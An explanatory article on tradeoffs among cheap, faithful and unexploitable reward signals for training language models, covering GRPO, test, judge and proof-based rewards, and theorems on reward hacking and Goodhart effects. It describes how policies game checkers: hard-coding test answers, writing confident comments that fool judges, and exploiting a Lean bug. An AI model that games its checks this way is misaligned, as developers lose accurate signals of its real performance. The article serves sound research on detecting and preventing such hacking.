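# Tradeoffs between cheap, faithful and unexploitable reward signals

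## Where reward signals come from and what is asked of them

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, something assigns that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning after first training the model to predict text. They use it to make the model follow instructions, suit people's preferences, and solve math and programming problems.

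A reward signal can come from software tests, a learned model of human preferences, another language model acting as a judge, a human rater or a formal proof checker. Each measures only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and training pushes the model towards whatever the stand-in rewards. Developers would like a source that they can afford to use many thousands of times, that agrees with what people want, and that a model cannot exploit. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argued in *The Verification Horizon* that most existing sources have only two of these three properties. It is an open question whether this limit applies to reward signals in general or only to the tools of 2026.

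### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs.

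The training loop has four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe for a popular algorithm called GRPO. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt. The reward source scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

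Finally, it changes the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other algorithms compute the advantage differently, but the update has the same form. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the update as the direction in weight space that would make a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was.

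Suppose the policy attempts a task eight times, and one attempt scores 1 while the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The algorithm receives only the number, so an attempt that earned its 1 through a trick produces just as large an update as one that solved the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) observes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the reward source accepts. But training can strengthen a behaviour only after the policy has produced it. In the mathematical model that Rad and colleagues use, a type of response that starts with zero probability stays there, whether it is a trick or a solution. Many developers also add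 a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which limits how far the policy can change to increase its reward, though Lambert notes that many training setups for reasoning models switch this penalty off.

### Five sources and one small function

A user might ask for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order, so that [3, 1, 3, 2, 1] becomes [3, 1, 2].

**Tests** run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy can see three tests: the list above, an empty list, and ["b", "a", "b"]. A function made of three if-statements, each returning the expected answer, passes all three but does not remove duplicates from any other list. For mathematics problems, the equivalent is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer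 key. The Qwen Team builds tests in bulk from public code repositories, where programmers' past fixes often include tests, and keeps those that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. These tests distinguish the old code from the fixed code, but they may not match the request the policy gets.

A **reward model** is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the model to many such choices. The usual fitting rule makes the probability that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

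P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%. The example shows why Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives. The procedure never runs the code. If raters tended to prefer functions with clear comments, perhaps because careful programmers write them, the reward model will score comments highly. The one-line answer `list(set(items))`, under a comment reading "preserves the original order, handles all edge cases", might then score higher than a correct function with no comment. Python sets do not keep order, so on the list above this line will usually return [1, 2, 3].

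A **judge** is an existing language model that needs no such fitting. The developer prompts it with instructions, the task and one or more responses, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, with instructions to disregard the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants. Presumably the prompt's designers thought a judge might otherwise be influenced by all of these. Some developers add a rubric, a checklist of points to score one by one, or let the judge run the code. A judge that works from the text alone can be misled by the same confident comment as the reward model.

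A competent **human rater** will probably catch the set trick, but may miss the flaws in a better function that goes through the list, keeps a set of the values seen so far and copies out each new one. This function works on numbers and words but crashes on a list of lists, because Python cannot put a list into a set. A rater who tries only numbers and words will approve it. Python also treats the number 1 and the truth value True as equal, so the function drops True from [1, True]. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the person asking wanted, and that person has most likely never thought about it. The Qwen Team points out that people often cannot state everything they expect until they see a counterexample.

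For a **formal check**, the developer writes the requirement as a logical statement, and the policy must prove that its function satisfies it. A small trusted program, called the kernel in the proof assistant Lean, checks every step of the proof. Suppose the statement requires that the output contain no repeats and exactly the values found in the input. This statement doesn't mention order, so a function that sorts the list and drops repeats satisfies it. The developer might add that the output must be obtainable from the input by deleting elements. Sorting now fails, but neither the words "keeps the order" nor the revised statement specifies which copy of a value to keep, so a function that keeps the last copies and returns [3, 2, 1] for the example list still passes.

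### Wrong verdicts and wrong specifications

The proof checker in that example applied its criterion correctly, but the criterion was not what the developer meant. The difference between what a check tests and what its author meant is the specification gap. A different fault occurs when the criterion matches the intent but the source misapplies it.

Both failures have occurred in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits collections of problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality, so a valid proof can omit the equality cases. The audit also describes wrong verdicts caused by a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. A proof-search command could report success although no theorem had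 gone through the ordinary kernel check, and at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on the bug. Lean's developers fixed it with a software update, but updating Lean cannot add the missing equality cases to the inequality problem.

The same distinction applies to the other sources. Suppose a judge's rubric has the single line "removes duplicates". If the judge credits the three if-statements, its verdict is wrong, but if it credits the sorting function, its verdict is right and the rubric is at fault. Gupta and Joshi stress that a better judge fixes only wrong verdicts. With tests, most of the problems are in the specification, because a comparison of two lists rarely gives a wrong result but three comparisons cover very little of the request. A specification can also require too much. The Qwen Team found that some tests taken from code repositories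 required programs to reproduce a spelling mistake in the original programmer's output, so a correct program would fail them.

### Counting errors

Here, the intended reward is the score an output would get if someone judged it exactly by what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the score the source actually gives. The intended reward depends on what the designer chooses to value. For example, Gupta and Joshi note that if a designer cares about sound reasoning, a right answer reached by faulty steps should count as wrong.

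A false positive is a wrong output that the source accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted; the false negative rate is the share of right outputs rejected. A single number combines the two:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts everything has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0, so its J is 0, the same as for a coin toss. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. A negative J means wrong outputs pass more often than right ones.

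J has a direct bearing on training. A right output earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong output earns the false positive rate. The difference between those averages is J. Rad and colleagues put this difference into the GRPO update and derived how p, the probability of a wrong response to a given prompt, changes over training:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out, more slowly the smaller J is. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is below zero, wrong responses take over. On this analysis, a mediocre checker with J above zero slows training but doesn't change the end result.

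The derivation assumes that errors depend only on whether the output is right or wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors random noise and distinguish them from systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the prompt or response, such as a format or a keyword. For example, a test server that crashes on one run in twenty, regardless of the code, makes random errors. A policy can't influence random errors, but it can learn to trigger or avoid systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

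J may be a poor guide to this, as the three visible tests show. Suppose that before training, a policy writes 600 correct functions, which all pass, and 400 wrong ones, of which four pass by hard-coding the answers. The false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. If training later turns every wrong response into a hard-coded one, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0, even though the tests are the same. J changes because it depends on the outputs being checked as well as the checker, and training changes those outputs.

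This may never happen on such an easy task, since correct functions earn the same reward and are far more common at the start. The risk is greater when honest success is rare. In the earlier example of eight attempts with a single pass, if the seven failures are honest attempts at a hard problem and the pass is a hard-coded answer, the hard-coded answer receives the full advantage of 2.65.

### Cheap, faithful, unexploitable

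A source is **cheap** if a developer can afford to set it up and to get as many labels from it as training needs. Even small experiments need many labels. Egashira and colleagues scored 256 responses at every training step, so a thousand steps would need 256,000 scores. The cost of set-up matters as much as the price per label. Checking a proof may take very little computing, but somebody has to write a formal statement for every new task.

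A reward source is **faithful** if it agrees with the intended reward on outputs that nobody built to fool it. It is **unexploitable** if it still agrees when a policy optimises for high scores.

The tests with a J of 0.99 before training were faithful on that population but also exploitable. The reward model that favors comments could be the same. Among functions that people write in good faith, clear comments may well go along with good code, so the model's scores would agree with careful human judgement. But a policy under training can write clear comments without writing good code.

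An agreement score measured on ordinary outputs can also make a reward source look worse than it will prove in training. For example, a checker that rejects correct answers unless they appear in a particular format does badly on ordinary outputs, so it is not faithful. But a policy can learn the format, after which the checker agrees with the intended reward again. In a controlled arithmetic task, Egashira and colleagues found that a false negative of this sort only delayed learning.

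### The three-way claim

The Qwen Team uses the words scalability, faithfulness and robustness for roughly these properties. In June 2026, it claimed that unit tests scale well and resist gaming fairly well but capture only a small part of what the user wants. It also claimed that language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a policy that keeps getting stronger can exploit them, and that review by human experts is faithful and robust but cannot scale.

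The entry for tests fits the definitions above only loosely. The three if-statements succeed because the tests cover so little, so a thin test is an exploitable one. Tests are hard to sway on the cases they do cover, since even a confident comment can't change the result of comparing two lists. Even this needs the qualifier "fairly", because policies in the Qwen Team's own training runs passed tests by looking up the published fix. The claim also leaves out formal checks, which are the strongest candidates for an unexploitable source as long as the statement is right. The paper separately describes reward models as cheap to run once trained but liable to exploitation as the policy improves.

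The Qwen Team argues for this claim but does not prove it. The team concludes from experience with four ways of rewarding coding agents that there is "an inherent tension" among the three properties. A footnote cites Rice's theorem of 1953, according to which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem does not imply the tradeoff, because a reward source need not decide every program. It can accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness, which means rejecting some correct programs but never accepting an incorrect one. Removing duplicates is simple enough that such proofs exist. The paper also relies on earlier proofs about reward hacking, the practice of getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and those proofs hold only under certain conditions.

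Elsewhere the team also concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable. Because this conclusion covers only fixed sources, it could be true even if developers could keep all three properties by repairing a source during training, and the team recommends continual repair.

### What "inherent" could mean

Some tasks seem to allow a reward signal that is cheap, faithful and unexploitable at once. One example is writing a function that removes duplicates from a list. A developer can write a correct reference function in a few lines, generate a thousand fresh lists of mixed contents for each attempt, keep them out of the policy's reach and compare the outputs. This takes little work or compute, and the fresh lists leave no fixed set of answers to hard-code. A function that fails only on some very rare list would go undetected, but it would earn no more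 reward than a correct one, so training would not favour it. Any theorem stating the tradeoff must therefore attach conditions to the task or claim only that no single method works for all tasks.

On a more modest reading, the tradeoff is a regularity among tasks whose intent nobody can fully write down. For example, a web page should look good, advice should help the person who asked, and a bug fix should be one the program's maintainers are glad to have. No reference function exists for any of these. Every cheap reward source relies on an incomplete description of the task, and a policy may exploit whatever the description omits to gain reward without doing the job. Such a regularity could have exceptions, and evidence from many tasks would count for or against it even without a proof.

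The tradeoff might also be only a limit of present technology. Egashira and colleagues write of "an inherent tradeoff between verification cost and accuracy", but their example is that a state-of-the-art language model may be too expensive to use as a checker, and such models get cheaper over time. If price and quality are the only obstacles, better and cheaper judges should loosen the tradeoff year by year. However, policies improve too, often through the same advances, so a stronger judge helps only to the extent that it improves faster than the policy it scores.

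## Theorems on when an incomplete reward can be exploited

Measurements of today's models cannot show whether the tradeoff will last, because judges and policies both keep improving. Mathematical results might show this, since they apply to models of any strength whenever their assumptions hold. Several of these results concern a reward that omits something the designer cares about, and give conditions under which a policy can raise its score at the expense of what was omitted.

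### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward. They call a proxy and an intended reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average intended reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies equally when the designer prefers one of them.

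Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A proxy that gives every policy the same average reward never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but a policy can learn nothing from it. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does is equivalent to it, so it can't be exploited. A developer would like a proxy between these extremes, simpler than the intended reward but still safe.

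Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If a policy is simply a list of rooms to clean, this pair is unhackable, because the robot can only increase its proxy reward by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which offsets the loss if it leaves the kitchen dirty. The pair is hackable if the proxy rewards only the attic, since it then gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Hackability also depends on the rooms' relative values. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the owner values the kitchen at 3, more than the other two rooms together.

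The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans each room with a probability of 50%, the expected proxy reward is 1.0 and the expected value to the owner is 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30% of the time, leaving the bedroom at 50%, the expected proxy reward rises to 1.1 but the expected value to the owner falls to 1.4.

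Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable pairs are the trivial and the equivalent ones. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If the policy can adjust these frequencies freely and by small amounts, and the two rewards disagree about any policies, some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent this, because small adjustments are still possible within those sets.

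With a finite set of policies there are no small adjustments, and Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy then always exists. One way to find it is to move the intended reward's weights gradually towards their opposites until two policies that the intended reward ranks differently first tie. The resulting proxy reverses no ranking but erases at least one distinction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line, since every pair would then tie at once and leave a trivial reward. Even an unhackable proxy may not be good enough, because the robot that receives no reward for the kitchen can earn full reward without ever cleaning it.

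### Which case resembles training

Training a language model looks more like the robot that adjusts its probabilities, since each update shifts the model's token probabilities slightly. But the theorem assumes that a policy can adjust its behaviour in every situation independently, which a network cannot do because it has far fewer weights than there are texts it might have to continue. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets of policies with restrictions like this have unhackable pairs and others do not.

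A newer proof of the theorem, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, suggests an answer for networks. It compares the directions in which a small change of policy increases each reward fastest. If these directions differ anywhere, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. This part of the proof needs only smoothness, so it should also apply to changes in a network's weights. The directions for an incomplete proxy and the intended reward are very unlikely to match at every setting of a large network's weights, so practically every proxy in use is hackable in the strict sense.

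Training will not necessarily take the harmful step, because it follows the direction in which the proxy increases fastest. The robot would clean the attic and the bedroom more often and leave the kitchen as it is, which makes the owner better off.

The function that removes duplicates, checked on fresh random lists, is another example. Suppose one policy always writes a function that fails only on a list that almost never comes up, and another writes a perfect function 99% of the time and nonsense otherwise. The first scores almost 1 and the second 0.99, while a designer who insists on complete correctness would give them 0 and 0.99. This pair of rewards is hackable, but training creates no incentive for the rare failure, because a policy that always writes the perfect function scores at least as well.

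Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a base policy on which the proxy and the intended reward correlate, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if the intended reward ends up lower than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The robot example shows the difference. If the robot starts by cleaning every room half the time, the owner gets 1.5 on average. Maximising the reward for the attic and bedroom brings the owner at least 2, so it isn't hacking under this definition.

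The theorem lends little support to the Qwen Team's three-way claim. It does not include cost, and if "unexploitable" meant "unhackable", the only useful source that qualified would be one that ranked every policy exactly as the designer does, a far stronger requirement than agreement on ordinary outputs. Developers need to know how much a policy loses by optimising an imperfect proxy, which depends on the proxy's errors.

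### A slower climb

The simplest kind of optimisation pressure is best-of-N: sample N outputs, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analysed it for a proxy reward P and an intended reward G that are jointly Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the relation between them. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be their correlation. Then

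G = r · P + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is bell-curve noise independent of P. The selection depends only on P, so it favours neither high nor low values of Z, and the winner's Z averages zero. This gives

expected G of the winner = r × expected highest P among the N outputs

A perfect checker has r = 1, so an imperfect one delivers a fraction r of the perfect checker's gain, whatever N is.

The highest of 4,096 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with a perfect checker therefore gives an output about 3.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, and selecting with a checker at r = 0.5 gives one about 1.8 better. In a simulation by Reddy M and Karmakar, the gain with the imperfect checker was 50.2% of the gain with the perfect one.

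In the Gaussian model, the winner's quality keeps rising with N, because the expected highest P increases and r remains the same positive number. The rise is slower than with a perfect checker, and the winner's score overstates its quality by more as N grows. A common approximation for large N implies that a checker with correlation r needs N^(1/r²) samples to match a perfect checker with N. For r = 0.5 and N = 16, that is 65,536. Reddy M and Karmakar found that the formula overstates the requirement by 8 to 24 times at such small N, and solving the exact equation gives a little under 3,000.

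The model is less reliable outside its own assumptions. Reddy M and Karmakar tested it on a task in which candidate programs had to reproduce the outputs of a hidden program. Running the programs gave the intended reward, and the proxy was a simple learned model that used only their surface features. With a correlation of about 0.5 and N = 4,096, the proxy obtained 32% of the perfect checker's gain instead of the predicted 50%. The quality of the selected programs levelled off after N = 256. In a smaller version of the task, the share of correct outputs that the selected programs matched rose until about N = 512, then fell to 10% at N = 2,048. Selection by running the programs reached 83% at the same N.

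The error can also go the other way. A language model's scores for real code had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, yet selecting by those scores obtained 74% of the possible gain at N = 32. The correlation covers the whole range of outputs, but selection depends mainly on whether the judge ranks good ones at the top. Reddy M and Karmakar predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4% by combining a rank-based correlation with the actual distribution of test results.

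### What makes quality fall

The winner's quality can fall as N grows only if the checker's errors are not Gaussian. Suppose a checker measures quality perfectly, except that one output in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 standard deviations to its score. The trick is unrelated to quality, and the correlation between score and quality is still 0.95. At N = 100, the sample usually contains no trick, and the winner is on average about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical output. At N = 4,096, the sample almost certainly contains a few tricks, and one of them gets the top score, so the winner is only about 1.0 standard deviations better than typical. The Gaussian checker reaches 1.8 at the same N, despite its much lower correlation of 0.5.

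In this example, quality would eventually recover at very large N, because all the tricks earn the same bonus and the best of them wins. It does not recover if larger and larger errors keep turning up. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed this possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, select the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and ask what happens to their quality as the threshold rises. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, an extreme proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error. The expected quality of the selected outputs then falls back to that of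 an unselected one. If the tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not solve the problem when scores are heavy-tailed, because a policy can achieve any average score by producing extreme outputs slightly more often, and the penalty can be arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They regard this as suggestive evidence about the errors, and think the errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

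If a trick is unrelated to quality, selecting for it can do no worse than choosing at random. But if the trick lowers an output's quality by 2 standard deviations, the winner at N = 4,096 is about 1 standard deviation worse than a typical output. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs an extreme case of such dependence. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest where quality is worst, so expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

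Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) confirmed in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence between quality and error is not enough on its own to stop selection from improving quality. When the two are Gaussian and correlated, quality still rises if it varies more than the error does. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors go with low quality, selection drives quality to its minimum, and surprisingly does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A developer would therefore need to know both how a source's errors relate to quality and how large they can get, and an ordinary agreement score doesn't measure either.

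Tests that score outputs 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed scores, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. A bounded reward still allows systematic errors such as hard-coded answers. With a pass-or-fail test, best-of-N picks one of the passing outputs at random, so a larger N cannot increase the share of passing outputs that use tricks. Reinforcement learning can increase that share because it changes how often the policy produces each kind of output.

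### Rewarding measurable work

So far, doing well on the proxy has not taken time or effort away from anything else the designer wants. But if the cleaning robot has time for only two rooms, rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom gives it a reason to stop cleaning the kitchen. Economists studied this problem in employment before it arose in AI. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. George Baker showed in 1992 that pay based on an imperfect measure of performance systematically distorts what workers do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies these results to AI.

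Their main result rests on four premises:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as correctness and readability. This is true of most tasks.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the designer cares about. Wang and Huang say that this holds for every realisable evaluation, but later name formal verification as a possible exception. A narrow task such as removing duplicates may be another.
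- The policy responds to the evaluation. If it did not, training would be useless.
- The policy has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions. Computation is certainly limited, but the dimensions need not compete for it. Careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and clearer, and Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens the effect.

They also assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the policy behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. Let w be the designer's weight on a quality, r its weight in the evaluation (not the correlation used earlier), and λ, between 0 and 1, the extent to which the evaluation drives the policy. The policy's own weight is

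λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)w for one that it does not

The policy therefore puts less effort into the qualities the reward does not cover than the designer would choose, and the overall result is worse than the best possible one.

Suppose correctness and readability matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, there are 100 units of effort, and the evaluation covers only correctness, with r = w = 1. The best division is 50 units each, for a total quality of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the policy's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability, for a total of 13.4, a loss of 5%. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99 units on correctness, and the loss is 23%. The theorem guarantees that there is some loss, but not that it is large. The loss is also relative to an ideal policy, so if training makes the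 policy more capable, both correctness and readability may still improve.

Wang and Huang also offer a distortion index, the policy's weight on a quality divided by the designer's, to predict which qualities a policy will neglect. They claim that a covered quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. But in the example, if r is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, correctness has an index of 0.95 and still gets about 78 units instead of the ideal 50. Because the budget is fixed, whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

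A fifth premise extends the argument to agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add more, because one tool's output may be the wrong input for another. The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. Suppose each tool and each pair adds one quality, and a developer can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 qualities and 50 checks, so coverage is 91%. With 100 tools there are 5,050 qualities and 500 checks, and coverage drops to 10%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

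One objection is that a single check of the final result can cover all the interactions together, since one score can depend on many qualities. In Wang and Huang's own model, a single score equal to the designer's weighted sum would lead the policy to the ideal division of effort. Comparing a function's output with the correct list also yields a single number, and it can catch a mistake in any part of the function. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback and so leaves every other direction in the space of qualities uncontrolled, but they confuse the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect them.

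A single score causes trouble when it fails to separate good outputs from bad ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its Proxy Compression Hypothesis on this problem. Under the hypothesis, a simplified reward can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. This is a hypothesis, not a theorem. How much a single score misses depends on the task, so we can't conclude from the number of tools that agents must become harder to reward.

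### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim an impossibility result that closely resembles the Qwen Team's. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a policy on a reward model fitted to people's choices. According to Sahoo and colleagues, no such system can be representative, tractable and robust at once when the population and the range of possible disturbances are large enough. They define the three properties as follows:

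- A policy is representative if the reward model's estimate of its value differs by at most ε from the average value that people in the whole population would give it.
- A training procedure is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision.
- A policy is robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average value to people stays above a chosen minimum under disturbances such as corrupted training data, hostile inputs or changed conditions.

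Sahoo and colleagues say they prove the trilemma, but they state it only informally. They assert, without a derivation, that the number of operations must grow at least in proportion to 2^d / (ε²nδ), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context and n is the size of the population. Because n is in the denominator, the bound gets smaller as the population grows if everything else is fixed, yet they argue that larger populations make the problem harder. In their limitations section, they describe their calculations as "complexity sketches" based on worst-case reasoning that may overstate the resources needed, and say they have no empirical validation.

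The definition of representativeness is also weaker than the argument requires. It concerns an average, which is easy to estimate for a fixed policy. If people rate the policy between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 of them gives the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Training is harder because the estimate has to stay accurate while the policy changes, but the paper does not prove that this makes the required resources grow exponentially.

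The three properties also differ from cheap, faithful and unexploitable. Representativeness is about whose values count, whereas faithfulness is agreement with the reward a designer has already chosen. A reward model could reproduce one designer's wishes perfectly and represent almost nobody else. Robustness is about how well the trained policy performs under disturbances, many of which come from outside. A policy can exploit its reward source even with no attacker, corrupted data or change in conditions. Tractability is about how fast the required resources grow, not whether a developer has enough of them. A polynomial requirement can exceed any budget, while an exponential one can be small when d is small. Even a complete proof of the RLHF trilemma would therefore not settle the Qwen Team's claim, and it would not apply to tests or formal checks, which need no model of human preferences.

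## Theorems on what a reliable check must cost

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, rely on a recognisable pattern to detect reward hacking, even if they log every response and score. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automated checks.) To find an incomplete reward's errors and reduce the harm it does, developers therefore need some information about correctness from outside the training loop. Theorems from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, show that obtaining this information can take very little computation when the claim to be checked is precise.

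### Two worlds with the same record

Moya and colleagues consider a checker that gives every response a 1 or a 0, does not change during training and never rejects a correct response. They define a hack as any wrong response that the checker accepts. The training record contains all the prompts, responses and verdicts, along with everything a developer could calculate from them, including the policy's weights and gradients.

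The proof compares two worlds with the same starting policy, checker and random numbers. In one, every accepted response is correct, while in the other, some are hacks. Training doesn't use correctness, so at the first step the policy gives the same response to the same prompt, the checker gives the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update in both worlds. Each later step therefore starts from the same policy and also matches, which makes the two records identical. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

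Knowing that hacks exist does not help the monitor find them. If every accepted response is labelled correct or hacked, and every label is then reversed, the record stays the same. A guess about a particular response that is right under one labelling is therefore wrong under the other, so the monitor's chance of error is at least 50% under at least one of them. Likewise, no update based on the record is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because an update that does this under one labelling does the opposite under the other. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not help, because the penalty contains no information about which direction is better.

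These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a monitor may still work on some tasks. For example, anyone who knows what a duplicate is can read three hard-coded if-statements and see that they don't remove duplicates in general. That knowledge comes from outside the record and excludes most of the labellings the proof allows. A language model could also supply that knowledge, but it would then be a second checker with errors of its own.

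A second checker may still be worth having. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates how much each additional checker contributes. If a checker accepts a share β of right outputs and a share α of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds that an output is right by β/α. A checker that accepts 80% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 8. If half of all outputs are right, 89% of those that pass one such checker are right, and 99.8% of those that pass three. But the result for three holds only if the checkers make their errors independently. A trick that fools all three gets past them as easily as it gets past one, and training against the three together will favour such tricks.

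### How hacks spread

According to Moya and colleagues, the hacked share, the proportion of accepted responses that are hacks, grows when the sum of two influences is positive, so hacks do not always take over. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a larger share tends to grow faster. Second, learning to avoid rejected responses has a side effect that can favour either hacks or correct responses, depending on which the policy represents as less like the rejected ones.

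In a small simulated task, the checker accepted two thirds of responses at the start. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses, correctness fell throughout training. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When they made up 10%, it rose for as long as the simulation ran. The acceptance rate rose in all three cases, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress.

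### What audits add

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct, which rules out every labelling that disagrees. Moya and colleagues use audited hacks to estimate the direction in weight space that makes hacks more likely. They remove the part of this direction that would change the acceptance rate, then subtract the rest from the training update. If acceptance grows as before and hacks become rarer, correct responses must become more common.

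They proved that the correction works under demanding conditions. The audits must cover every hack that the policy has any chance of producing, and the correction must stay strong enough throughout training. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a checker with no false negatives. If q(t) is the hacked share at time t, then

q(t) ≤ q(0) · e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on hacks, and D is an upper limit on how strongly the checker's rewards push towards hacks. The first term shrinks to zero but the second does not, so a steady push may leave some hacks in place, though fewer if the correction is stronger.

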